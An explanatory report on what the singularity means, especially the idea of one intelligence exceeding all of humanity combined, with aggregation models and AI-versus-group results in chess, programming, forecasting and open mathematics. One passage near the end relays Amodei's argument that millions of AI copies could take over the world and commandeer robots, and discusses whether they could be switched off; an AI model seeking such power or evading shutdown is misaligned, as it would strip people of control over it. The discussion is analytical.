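# The singularity as one intelligence exceeding all of humanity combined: definitions, arguments and forecast dates

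## What the singularity has meant

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technical change, usually driven by greater-than-human intelligence, outruns human prediction or control. The idea dates back to the 1950s, and its definition has never settled. Some writers mean change too fast for people to follow. Others mean the point at which human minds are surpassed by a machine or by an augmented human, a person whose mental ability technology has raised (by a brain implant, say). A stricter definition, now common in newspapers, is the moment when one intelligence can do more than all living humans combined. This report calls that the combined-humanity threshold. None of the four people who shaped the idea defined the singularity that way, although Ray Kurzweil, the most recent of them, wrote a sentence that is easy to mistake for this definition.

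### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word first appears in this sense in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and one of the founders of computing, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life that came with it. Ulam wrote that history therefore seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity", beyond which human life could not go on in its present form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, so it is unclear how much of the wording is von Neumann's. That sentence is about the growing pace of change, judged only against the familiar way of living, and does not mention machine intelligence.

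Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces the metaphor to black holes rather than to mathematics. That origin fits later writers better than these two men, who would have known "essential singularity" as a standard term in complex analysis for a point near which a function behaves wildly.

The British statistician I. J. Good (1966), in a paper that most writers date to 1965, introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with one person at a time. A machine that was far better than any physicist at physics, any lawyer at law, and so on through all the professions would meet it, even if the machine did less physics in a year than the world's physicists do between them. Good's definition is therefore weaker than one that compares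 the machine with all people together.

The difference between surpassing any one person and surpassing humanity as a whole matters to Good's own argument. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. He called the resulting rapid growth in machine intelligence an "intelligence explosion". He added that the intelligence "of man" would then fall far behind, shifting from any one man to mankind without remarking on it. But nobody designs a modern processor alone. A machine that outdoes the best single designer has not outdone the profession unless it also runs very fast or in many copies, and Good's definition requires neither.

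Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, gave the word its present fame. Vinge was a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, and he thought von Neumann had only had normal progress in mind. For Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get no more than a glut of technical riches. His event is the creation, by technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence, and he listed four routes to it:

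- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as one superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the natural human intellect.

Only the first of Vinge's routes to the singularity is AI in the ordinary sense. He called the work on networks and human-computer links intelligence amplification, and suspected it was the easier route because humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems of development. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Eden later argued that "singularity" therefore covers two quite different scenarios. In the AI scenario, people may face one of the greatest threats to their existence, while in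 the amplification scenario, their descendants overcome disease and ageing.

The phrase "greater than human" does not specify how many humans the intelligence is being compared with. Most of Vinge's examples suggest a comparison with one person. An augmented person, for example, is superhuman compared with an ordinary person. The network that wakes up is different because people are among its parts, so comparing its abilities with those of all humanity would count some of the same people on both sides.

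He also distinguished two ways of being superhuman. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs much faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind that is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of dog thought, however fast it ran, would ever add up to one human insight. A faster mind might match the output of many people, but it would not obviously be able to do anything that no number of people could do. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

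In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil defines the Singularity by the pace of change, as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly and deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects the twenty-first century to bring something like twenty thousand years of progress rather than a hundred, according to a passage that appears in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011). In a set of questions and answers about his book, he places the Singularity at the point where technical progress becomes too fast for "unenhanced human intelligence" to follow. The word "unenhanced" matters because people who have merged with their machines could presumably keep up.

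Definitions also differ on whether the singularity is a period or a moment. Vinge's notes for a *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) put Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", in which the transition lasts years and people may disagree about when it begins and ends. In a "hard takeoff", the whole transition takes a very short time.

### All of humanity combined

In the same questions and answers, Kurzweil sets the date at 2045 and expects the machine intelligence built that year to be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by a research group that studies AI forecasts, gives the figure as the total computing capacity that the world produces in a year, though Kurzweil's sentence is easily mistaken for a claim about a single mind.

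A billionfold lead also comes well after the threshold meant here, since a quantity that ends up a billion times larger than another must have drawn level with it about thirty doublings earlier. AI Impacts reports that Kurzweil declines to call the early 2030s a singularity, because the expansion of intelligence by then will not yet be profound enough. His 2045 date is therefore not a forecast of when one AI overtakes all of humanity, because he isn't measuring a single AI and his own reckoning puts the overtaking earlier.

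Jim Shimabukuro, editor of the online *ETC Journal*, quotes a *Daily Mail* article of 11 October 2025 in which William Hunter gives two meanings of the singularity. The usual one is technological advance beyond humanity's control, but Hunter says people often use the term for the moment an AI becomes "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". He does not say how anyone would add up the intelligence of humanity. Some technologists also make this comparison, including Elon Musk, who has made a forecast about AI smarter than all humans together.

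Hunter then cites an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as a prediction that the singularity could come by 2026. The passage Hunter quotes describes an AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" that works at ten to a hundred times human speed. Such a system may be able to do the work of many laureates, but a date for it is not a date for surpassing all of humanity combined, and the article doesn't explain the difference.

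More recent statements again tend to emphasize the pace of change. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single decisive tipping point. This makes reasonable sense as a remark about speed or the early part of a soft takeoff, but little sense as a report that one system has just surpassed all of humanity combined, since that would be a tipping point.

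### Where the threshold fits among the definitions

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sorted the meanings he found in the literature into nine:

- **A. Accelerating change:** exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change alongside it (Kurzweil).
- **B. Self-improving technology:** better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
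- **C. Intelligence explosion:** smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop (Good).
- **D. Emergence of superintelligence.**
- **E. Prediction horizon:** rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge (Vinge).
- **F. Phase transition:** a shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans or AIs in humanity's place.
- **G. Complexity disaster:** growing interconnection raises the payoffs and the instability together, until a crisis.
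- **H. Inflexion point:** the moment when large-scale growth stops speeding up and starts to slow.
- **I. Infinite progress:** the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in a finite time.

The combined-humanity threshold is not listed as a separate meaning. The nearest is meaning D, superintelligence, which is usually defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. That definition does not specify whether to count humans singly or together. The combined-humanity threshold counts them together, which sets a demanding standard. The other meanings mostly concern how the world might reach superintelligence, or what would follow. Acceleration is not necessary to reach it, because, as Sandberg points out, a machine whose ability grew in a straight line would one day pass a fixed human level.

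Sandberg finds three main groups in his list: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made much the same division, recorded on the discussion site LessWrong as three "schools" named after Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. The schools are hard to reconcile. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of superhuman machines, and so claims to see beyond the horizon that Vinge thought opaque.

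Eden is more hopeful that the careful accounts share a core, which he identifies as acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But he places superintelligence at the level where traditional measures such as IQ tests become meaningless. This causes a difficulty for the popular definition, because a claim that one mind exceeds eight billion others needs a measure that still works.

To judge forecasts, we need separate names for three events. The any-human threshold is when an AI outperforms every individual human, which is close to what Good described. The combined-humanity threshold is when one intelligence can do more than all living humans together. The third, growth that becomes infinite in a formula, is Sandberg's meaning I. Sandberg says that few people, if any, find it plausible as a description of the world, and he complains that the word "singularity" has led critics to assume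 everybody believes in it and to dismiss the subject as unphysical.

The gap between surpassing every individual human and surpassing all of humanity combined depends on the aggregation rule, which turns many people's abilities into one score. If humanity's score is that of its best member, an AI that surpasses every individual also surpasses humanity combined. The same AI may still fall very far short if the score is a sum or measures the output of organised groups.

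### Three kinds of growth

Forecasts of all three events rest on curves, and three curves come up again and again.

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, stays the same. The quantity eventually passes every finite level but never becomes infinite.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, and so on, infinitely many doublings take only 40 years in total, so the formula reaches infinity on a definite date.

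A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

In the table each quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 20. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 35 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 40 | 3.5 |
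| 40 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 100 | 32 | no value | 8.6 |

For the first twenty years the columns stay within about a tenth of one another, so slightly noisy data from that period could not show which curve produced it. But by year 39 the hyperbolic figure is ten times the exponential one. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil observes that a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, and he thinks this is why even sophisticated commentators underestimate the future. A short stretch of an S-curve or a hyperbola likewise looks exponential, so a forecaster who assumes exponential rather than linear growth can still guess too high or too low.

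Sandberg writes the growth rate of a stock of knowledge X as X′ = gX^φ, where g is a constant. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, every gain in knowledge speeds up further gains more than proportionally, and X reaches infinity in finite time. The logistic version is X′ = r(K − X)X, where r sets the speed and K is the ceiling. As X nears K, K − X approaches zero and so does growth. Kurzweil's own law is a fourth case, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. This growth is steeper than anything in the exponential column, but X remains finite on every date.

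Sandberg thinks a hyperbolic model can be useful even though it reaches infinity at a finite date. It can fit the present and the near future well, but some factor it leaves out becomes dominant before that date. The predicted infinity is then a sign that the current pattern of growth is about to end.

Both thresholds are finite levels, so a quantity can reach either one without a blow-up. If the combined-humanity threshold were 12 on the table's scale, the hyperbolic quantity would pass it before year 37, the exponential one would pass it shortly before year 72, and the logistic one would never reach it.

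## What it would take for one mind to exceed everyone together

The combined-humanity threshold compares one intelligence with everyone alive, and neither side of the comparison is well defined. A model that runs as a million copies could count as one intelligence or as a million. People can do far more with libraries, companies and computers than without them. Depending on the definitions used, the threshold may be just above the ability of the best living person or billions of times higher.

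### Each person or all together

A statement that AI outperforms "all humans" can mean that it outperforms each person or that it outperforms everyone combined, and the wording often doesn't make clear which the writer meant. "All" has the same two meanings in "all the passengers weigh less than 150 kilos", which is about each passenger, and "all the passengers weigh less than ten tonnes", which is about their combined weight.

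The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, leaves open whose performance an AI must exceed. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, describes AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, but he doesn't specify whose performance either.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", grades AI systems task by task against adults who have the relevant skill. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks.) A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile and an "Expert" system at least the 90th. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the top level as "Superhuman (outperforms 100% of humans)". A percentile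 is a position in a ranking of individuals, so 100% clearly means better than the best person at the task, which is the any-human threshold.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is less clear. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released it on 22 October 2025, according to an Asia Times article by one of the signatories. It calls for a prohibition on building AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person or everyone together. The more natural reading is that the AI would outperform whoever is best at each task. The difference would matter in a law, since a ban on AI that beats each person would take effect much sooner than a ban on AI that beats everyone together. Amodei's phrase "more capable than everyone", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted from one of his essays, has the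 same ambiguity.

Two definitions compare the machine with groups of people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, reserves the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. It describes this level as similar to the top level of the earlier scheme, but with groups of experts in place of individual ones. Two people worked on both papers, so this is good evidence that "100% of humans" in the earlier scheme meant each person individually.

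In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo grades systems by a time limit, t. A t-AGI does better at most mental tasks than the majority of human experts could do within that limit. A one-minute AGI would be better at answering questions about a short text, and a one-month AGI at things like founding a start-up. For superhuman systems, he adds the number of people, so a (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which is the combined-humanity threshold with a time limit. The newspaper version has no time limit and probably needs one, because people can do things in a century that they can't do in a year.

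### One mind or many copies

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, two of which resemble Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, according to the companion entry, Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains.

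A speed superintelligence is clearly one mind, but speed may not be enough for it to exceed everyone together. Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs through about two billion cycles. Even on the very generous assumption that this whole ratio turned into speed of thought, one mind would do the thinking of ten million people, or one in every 830 now alive. Vinge also doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach human insights, and the same doubt would apply to the quality of this mind's thinking.

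This arithmetic does not apply to a quality superintelligence, because it might solve a problem that no number of people could solve. It would then have exceeded everyone at that problem, but a single copy working at human speed still could not write all the world's software or diagnose all its patients.

Only the collective form easily reaches humanity's scale, but it is hard to see why a collective should count as one mind. *Superintelligence*, Pollock's notes on Bostrom's book, records the view that an organisation with enough collective intelligence is a collective superintelligence. If a loose association of intellects can be one intelligence, then humanity has some claim to be one too, and the comparison is between two populations rather than between a mind and a species.

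Amodei describes advanced AI as both a single model and a population. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he refers to the AI that outdoes Nobel laureates as "an AI model", in the singular, but its owners can run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he asks readers to imagine that country as 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist.

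There are decent reasons to treat such a country as one intelligence. Its members start out with the same program and the same memories. Genewein and colleagues add that, unlike human coworkers, the copies can share their experience at high bandwidth and pool the changes that learning makes inside each of them, so all of them can know what one has learned. But two copies working on unrelated tasks have no thoughts in common while they work. Amodei also imagines owners training groups of copies further for particular jobs, after which the copies would no longer all run the same program.

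Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, and they set the bar at large groups of experts so that they don't have to separate individuals from collectives. That is sensible in a paper about routes to more capable AI, but it is less useful for dating the moment when a *single* mind overtakes humanity, because the date then depends partly on how many computers its owner can afford. Such a forecast should include the number of copies.

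### A person with machines

Biology alone is unlikely to produce an augmented human who exceeds everyone together. Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of a thousand embryos might add up to 24.3 IQ points in one generation, which could produce very clever people but not one who could rival eight billion others. He doubted that drugs or gene therapy would raise intelligence much further. He also argued that designing a brain implant good enough to make its user superintelligent is as hard as building general AI.

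The remaining possibility is a person joined to very powerful machines. The machines would have to do most of the thinking, because people process a great deal internally but take in and give out information slowly, as Genewein and colleagues note in another context. An implant could speed up this exchange, but the brain would still run at its own pace, so the person's share of the work would shrink to choosing goals and judging results.

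One way to tell whether such a person still matters is to compare their machines' results with and without them. This applies an alternative definition of ASI that Genewein and colleagues consider, a system that performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans helping. If the machines do equally well without the person, they have crossed the threshold on their own, but if the results get much worse, the person and machines have crossed it together.

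Deciding which machines are part of the person is harder. There is no obvious reason to count a chip inside the skull but not the same chip on a desk. But if every tool counts, whoever gives orders to Amodei's 50 million geniuses is already an augmented human of the required kind, and a president with a large civil service is a weaker example. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that AI may further dissolve "the neatly defined human single person". If so, the phrase "a single augmented human" will get vaguer just as it starts to matter. A fair comparison can at least give both sides the same equipment, so that if one person keeps an AI assistant, the other 8.3 billion people do too.

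### Humanity with and without its tools

Whether an AI could exceed all of humanity combined depends on what people are allowed to use in the comparison. Without writing, instruments or organisations, eight billion people would be easy to exceed, because they could not design a processor, however clever each of them was. If they keep everything they own, including the AI, then the AI could never exceed them, because they could use it to do anything it can do.

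Genewein and colleagues run into a version of this problem. Better technology makes people more capable, so the human performance an ASI must exceed keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. They therefore fix technology and knowledge at 2010 levels and imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem. An ASI must reliably outperform such a group, and do so perhaps ten times faster or more, which means beating hundreds of thousands of expert-years of work in a year or less.

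A system that passes the frozen target has beaten an imaginary workforce, but it may not have beaten the real one, which has today's software and AI. Letting people use all AI except the system being tested would be closer to what most readers understand by "humanity". But each better rival model would then raise the bar, and two equally good systems from different companies might keep each other below the threshold indefinitely.

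A group the size of a large corporation may be a fair stand-in for the whole species on a single problem. Genewein and colleagues use "human collective" to mean the best that people drawn from the entire population could achieve, either as individuals or in a group of the optimal size. Adding people beyond that size doesn't help, so a system that beats the optimal group at a problem has beaten everyone at it.

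But humanity works on millions of problems at once. A system might beat the best possible team on any single problem and still run in too few copies to match humanity's total output. So "exceed" can refer to ability on a single problem or to the volume of work done in a year, and a system could pass one mark years before the other. Ngo leaves the number of copies out of his definition. He expects the bottleneck to be whether an AI can do a task at all, and thinks that once it can, a negligible part of the world's computing power will usually be enough. This is persuasive for a task that takes one expert an hour, but much less so when the standard is a year's work by eight billion people, because volume is a large part of that standard.

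### Three ways to add people up

To compare volumes of output, we need a rule for combining people's contributions. Call the output of one typical person working alone a human-equivalent, and suppose that N such people together produce Nᵃ human-equivalents. If a is 1, their contributions add up. If a is ½, a group has to be four times as large to produce twice as much. If a is 0, extra people contribute nothing and only the best member counts.

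The table applies these rules to 8.3 billion people. The last two columns show the factor by which each copy of an AI must outperform a typical person, in speed and quality combined, for all the copies together to match humanity. They assume that copies combine by the same rule as people, so the factor is (8.3 billion ÷ number of copies)ᵃ.

| Rule | Humanity in human-equivalents | Lead needed with 1 million copies | Lead needed with 50 million copies |
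|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (a = 1) | 8.3 billion | 8,300 times | 166 times |
| Square root (a = ½) | about 91,000 | 91 times | 13 times |
| Best member only (a = 0) | about 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured *a* for humanity. The "about 1" in the last row also uses a different unit, the best member of humanity, who is a good deal better than a typical person.

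Even so, the table shows how much of the disagreement could come from how minds are added up. On the plain sum, Amodei's 50 million geniuses, at 100 times human speed, would amount to five billion people. To match humanity, each would also have to be about 1.7 times as productive as an ordinary person working at the same speed, which people more capable than any Nobel laureate presumably would be. By the square-root rule, a thirteenfold speed advantage is enough, which is near the bottom of his range. But faster thinking doesn't increase output by the same factor, because, as Amodei himself says, cells and animals run at a fixed speed. A biologist who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for the experiment.

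Copies might also combine better than people do, or worse. If the output of copies added up in full while that of people grew only with the square root of their number, 91,000 copies of an AI no better than an ordinary person would match all of humanity. That can't be right for ordinary work, where people's output roughly adds up too, as when a million teachers teach about a million classes. The square root is at best a rule for large groups working on one hard problem. Copies might combine worse because copies of one model know much the same things, even though Fortune (2026) described Amodei's country as having the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Adding a copy adds labour but very little knowledge, whereas adding a person usually adds some of both.

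The popular version of the threshold generally compares computer hardware with the plain sum of all human brains. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts the argument that a $1,000 computer might match "all human brains added together" by around 2045. One flaw it lists is that a computer's power depends on its software as well as its hardware. Adding up brain capacity also leaves out what people lose or gain by working together.

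Research on groups has found both losses and gains. In rope-pulling trials that the French engineer Max Ringelmann published in 1913, eight men together pulled about half as hard as the sum of their separate efforts. The eight were therefore worth about four, which is less than the sum but more than the square root of eight (2.8). Larger communities can exceed the sum. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues reported in 2007 that when the population of an American metropolitan area doubles, its patents increase by a factor of about 2.4, although inventive people also move to big cities. Neither result is much of a guide to eight billion people, because a rope team is tiny and a city does not work on a single problem.

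The nature of the work probably matters more than the headcount. Pollock's notes include Bostrom's point that some problems don't split into parts that people can work on in parallel, so a quality superintelligence might solve a problem that defeats a collective. Scientific discovery seems to fall between problems that split and problems that don't. Amodei estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and says that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which favours the best-member rule. He also thinks that many of these discoveries are independent of one another and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more, which favours a sum, at least across talented researchers. Amodei is a former biologist and doesn't claim to have measured any of this, but his judgements suggest that no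 single exponent will fit even one science.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity at all

These calculations assume that intelligence is a quantity that can be added up. Müller objects that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat it as a single scale on which every intelligent agent could be ranked, and that neither discusses at any length what intelligence is. If one system is better at chess and another at chemistry, ranking them requires deciding how much each skill matters. Current AI illustrates the problem because its abilities are very uneven across tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging", the lowest AI level, at most other tasks.

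IQ scores rank people but can't be added together, so two people with an IQ of 100 do not make one person with an IQ of 200. Anyone who describes an AI as more intelligent than all humans combined assumes that intelligence can be added up like weight, although the familiar measures are more like positions in a race.

The usual reply is to measure what agents can do. Morris and colleagues make this their leading principle: define AGI by capabilities and leave aside the processes behind them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, carried the idea to its limit with a formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π:

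Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable task μ. V is the agent's expected reward on the task, and K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the task, so simpler tasks get more weight. No one can compute this score, because no general method exists for computing K. Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide to what intelligence means over ever wider ranges of tasks. Different weights would give a different ranking, which is Müller's point.

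Still, comparing performance on tasks avoids having to add up individual people's intelligence. Humanity can enter the test as one competitor, organise itself as well as it can, and submit one answer per task, so the test measures what people achieve together. If the AI won on every task, it would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted. Müller's objection therefore has little force against a definition like Ngo's when the AI's lead is nearly universal, but it has full force while the AI wins some tasks and loses others, which may be the case for a long time. Some tasks would never have a clear winner. Amodei gives the example of chaotic systems such as three bodies orbiting one another, where even an extremely powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people with computers can today.

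Another reply is to compare power over outcomes instead of intelligence, and ask who would prevail. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that his country of geniuses, if for some reason it chose to, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" and imposing its will on everyone else. Its 50 million members would equal only 0.6 per cent of the world's population, so on Amodei's view the AI could pass this threshold long before it matched humanity's headcount. He answers the objection that the geniuses have no bodies by arguing that they could take over existing robots or build new ones, and that people already get a great deal done through others they have never met.

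People can recognise power without agreeing on a theory of intelligence. But power depends on much more than ability, including who controls the electricity supply, the weapons and the computers on which the AI runs. An AI well short of humanity's combined ability could win because people usually fail to act together, and somebody could switch off a far more capable one in time to stop it.

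## How today's AI compares with groups of people

Nobody has tested an AI against all of humanity, but AIs have been tested against teams, crowds and, in mathematics, everyone who has ever tried a given problem. The results depend a good deal on how the people combine their efforts. The clearest example is an old chess game between one person and a very large crowd.

### One player against fifty thousand

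In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked chess player, played a game over the internet against a World Team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. The team played whichever move got the most votes, even if it fell short of a majority. Four strong young players published recommended moves, and team members argued about them in an online forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

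So one person beat tens of thousands at a mental task, but he beat only the crowd's output under one particular rule, and voting is a poor rule for hard chess positions. The Marquis de Condorcet published the relevant mathematics in 1785. If 10,000 people choose independently between two moves, and each has a 51 per cent chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person's chance is 49 per cent, that figure drops to about 2 per cent. Voting magnifies whatever tendency the voters share, so it works badly when the move that looks natural is the losing one.

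The World Team played far better than its typical member because many voters followed Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who drew on the forum's analysis. On move 58 her recommendation did not reach the voters in time, and they chose a move that hastened their defeat. Much of the crowd's strength seems to have come from finding its best analysts and deferring to them, which is closer to the best-member rule than to a sum. Kasparov, the best player, was the team's opponent, so the game compared him with everyone else. A team that included him could have matched him by copying his moves.

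### A programming contest

The International Collegiate Programming Contest gives each team of three students one computer and five hours. At the 2025 world final, 139 university teams faced 12 problems. The best team solved 11, while OpenAI's system solved all 12 under the same time limit.

No team solved the problem that the winners missed, so the pooled answers of all 139 teams would still have solved only 11 problems. The system therefore did better than the combined results of more than 400 students, although those students never worked together as one group. This is a stronger result than beating the best team, but it covers a tiny range of work. The people who set the contest already had solutions, so the twelfth problem was new to the contestants but not to humanity. OpenAI also says that its GPT-5 model solved 11 of the problems and a separate experimental model solved the last,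 so "one intelligence" describes the system only loosely.

### Forecasting against crowds

Forecasts are easy to pool and can eventually be checked against events. On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the cup, run by the forecasting website Metaculus, hundreds of entrants give probabilities on questions that will resolve within about four months, such as the price of Brent crude. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing power and data.

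The cup ranks entrants individually, so this was a win over each individual in the field, which may not include the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that enters the cup, and so has no obvious reason to play the results down. In the autumn cup, Metaculus (2026) has set a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras, against the pooled prediction of its whole community, a contest closer to Kasparov's game. The result is due in January 2027.

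A stricter series of tests pools both sides. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the ten best bots on identical questions, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. At −20, the bots would typically have given 57 per cent to an outcome to which the Pros gave 70. These are the results so far, the latest of them from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

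| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would show one at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The teams could still differ slightly, since a hundred or so questions are too few to detect a small difference. In spring, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

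The best individual Pros are still ahead of the bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Bots may gain more from pooling than Pros do. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. But bigger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An unweighted median counts the weakest bot's forecast as much as the strongest's, much as the World Team's vote counted its members equally.

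The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, makes a similar comparison. ForecastBench scores AI systems against the median of a group of superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from that median. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above it on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

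The superforecasters gave their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest here, but I think the objection is right in principle.

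Taking the median of several forecasts discards information that the forecasters could combine through discussion. Suppose that two forecasters start from even odds, and each has an independent piece of evidence that triples the odds of an event. Each forecasts 75 per cent, so their median is also 75 per cent. If they shared their evidence, they would reach odds of nine to one, or 90 per cent.

A reader of an earlier post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of a group. That objection no longer applies to Cassi's system, which pools several models.

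Market prices are a harder test than a median because people who are confident in their information can bet more and so have more influence on the price. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price on its market questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the records of 527 forecasters up to 11 August and found that, after correcting for multiple tests, none had beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Anyone can match the market by copying it, and Good Judgment notes that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it was given. An AI's parity with a crowd is therefore much less impressive when the AI was given the crowd's forecast.

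All these questions are also only about whether or how much something will happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Problems that nobody had solved

To solve an open problem, an AI has to outdo the combined efforts of everyone who has tried it so far. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test made up of 68 that Bloom considered significant and difficult, all of them open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem and has to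 stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran five models, and four solved nothing. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups raised its total to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Including the failed attempts, which took most of the money, the total was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Luck also played a part, as Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in only one of three.

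Requiring a Lean proof probably makes these scores understate mathematical ability, because a model could find the right argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, on unit distances, its written proof took 18 pages, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

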